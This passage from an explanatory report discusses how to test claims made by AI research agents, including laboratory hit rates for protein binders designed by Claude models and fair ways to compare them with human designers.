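| A-Lab made a new compound | A known disordered compound fits the X-ray pattern as well | A more sensitive measurement of the sample finds no ordering | Another laboratory follows the recipe and gets a known compound |
| CDO1 regulates the response to radiation | Random genes correlate with it as strongly | The correlation is absent in other breast cancer cell lines | Cells respond in the same way with CDO1 switched off |
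| ART's RNA guides its enzyme | The virus makes no RNA from the repeats | Many related viruses have the enzyme but no repeats | The enzyme works in the same way without the RNA |

Of the three checks, only a new experiment can separate cause from correlation. In the pump project, an engineer would have to wear down the bearings of a healthy pump and listen for the whine to find out whether worn bearings cause it. But a new experiment is not always the best check. Palgrave and Schoop needed only the existing measurements to undermine a claim based on hundreds of experiments. Reanalysis is also the quickest way to find a coding error or an overlooked explanation. Its main weakness is that a chance pattern in the data will still be there when the data are reanalysed. Testing the claim on new data exposes chance patterns, but not a bias that affects both datasets.

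### Laboratory tests that count the failures

Scripps AI Enablement ranks laboratory validation as the strongest evidence about research agents and lists more than ten examples, including tests of the drug candidates proposed by Robin, the system that looked for a treatment for vision loss. But it lists what worked without saying how many predictions failed.

In 2026, Anthropic had two of its models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. People did little beyond writing the initial instructions. A design counted as a hit if it attached to its target in a laboratory test. *Claude accelerates protein design* reports overall hit rates above 20% for both models across 15 targets, with rates on individual targets ranging from 0% to 90%.

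A binding test is much more severe than asking an expert whether a design looks plausible, because the design either binds the target protein or does not, and the agent's arguments cannot change the result. Reporting the hit rate matters, as does disclosing how many papers a system submitted, because one success among many attempts can be weak evidence. With 20 designs, the chance of at least one binder is 99% if 20% of designs work and 53% if only 3.7% do.

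eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that human designers in an earlier competition to bind a protein called RBX1 had a success rate of 3.7%, and that Mythos Preview achieved 40% on the same target. But the entrants may have used older design software, and the average entrant may have been far from the best. A fairer comparison would give human experts the same software, the same number of designs and the same laboratory test. Running the software on its default settings, without a person or Claude, would show how much Claude contributed to the 40%.

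According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside laboratories tested the binders, but Anthropic reported the results itself and they have not been through outside peer review. Anthropic chose well-studied proteins as targets so that it could compare its hit rates with published ones. Claude may therefore have read about proteins that bind them. A design adapted from a published binder would still be a genuine hit, but it would be weaker evidence that Claude can design a binder for a protein that nobody has worked on. Anthropic also included two novel targets, 15-PGDH and GDF-8, and the hit rates on those are better evidence of that ability.
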